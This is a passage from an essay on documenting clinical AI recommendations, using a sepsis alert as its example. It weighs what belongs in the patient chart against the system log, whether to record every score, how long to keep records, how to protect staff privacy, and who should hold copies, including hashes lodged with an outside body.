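The chart should contain what the next clinician needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends recording the output that the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation. For the sepsis alert, software could write most of that in one line: "Sepsis alert 03:12 (score 0.81, no white-cell count), dismissed 03:20, already being treated." The full input list, display template and hashes can stay in the system log, under the same event number.

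That line should appear even though the physician dismissed the alert. Otherwise, a patient who requests the chart may never learn that there was an alert. These lines could clutter the chart, so I would limit them to alerts about conditions that can kill or permanently injure.

HL7, which maintains a widely used format for exchanging health data, allows a similar split in its guide *AI Transparency on FHIR*. The guide requires a label on any data that AI has influenced, but doesn't always require the fuller account of how AI influenced it. The label is useful to a clinician, but a court would also need the account.

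Keeping patient data out of the log is harder. An ISO draft standard on EHR audit trails presumes that the log holds only identifiers and links, while the EHR keeps the old and new values of every field. This protects privacy, but only provides a full record if the EHR keeps the old values and the links still work after the hospital next changes its software. A sepsis model has few enough inputs that the hospital should copy them into the log and protect it as carefully as the chart.

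### Every recommendation or only the important ones

Nobody can tell at the time which recommendations will matter. A sepsis score of 0.08 that raises no alert looks unimportant until the patient goes into shock. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for clinical AI agents, gives each decision a risk tier and lists the required sign-offs. The risk tier seems a better basis than the score for deciding how much to record, because every sepsis score, even a low one, would fall in a high tier.

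Sampling can also hide failures that affect few people. In New York, Noori and colleagues analysed 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. Among the 2,122 for evening appointments, the model predicted that 32% of patients would miss them, but 59% did. A random 1% sample would have included about 21 of those appointments, too few to measure the error well.

The hospital should therefore keep a compact record of every sepsis score, with the inputs, model version, output and time. When an alert appears, it should also record what the screen showed, who the users were and how they responded. It could delete bulky material, such as screen images or an agent's full trace, after 90 days unless there was an alert, a serious deterioration or a complaint. The 90 days are a guess, so a hospital should check how long its own patients take to complain.

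### How long to keep it, and who should hold it

Keeping the compact record for as long as the patient's chart is a reasonable compromise between long claim periods and privacy limits, but it would not help a patient who discovers the harm after both have been deleted.

Staff need protection as well. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns against turning documentation into indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians, and Ojewale and colleagues want access to logs to be auditable. A named physician's dismissal times should be available only for a claim, a patient's request or a safety review, and the physician should be able to see who viewed them.

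Each possible custodian has a weakness. The maker knows what its model produced, but it may become a defendant or go out of business. The hospital knows what its staff did, but it is even more likely to become a defendant. An outside body would be more independent, but storing a full copy of every record there would be expensive and give hackers another target.

I would have the hospital hold the complete record and the maker keep a signed copy of the version, inputs and output for the same period. The model's software would send an outside body only a hash and a serial number for each alert, before the alert reaches the hospital's log. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes something similar, with patient data in protected storage and hashes on a ledger shared by authorised institutions. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could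 run such a ledger.

If the hospital and the maker both said they had no record of alert 88213, the family could use the hash held by the outside body to prove that the alert had existed, and a judge could ask what happened to it. The outside body couldn't restore the lost alert from its hash.

A hospital that can't build all this at once should first record the version, the inputs, the output, what the screen displayed and what the user did, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these later. Links to outcomes can wait, because the outcomes will still be in the chart.
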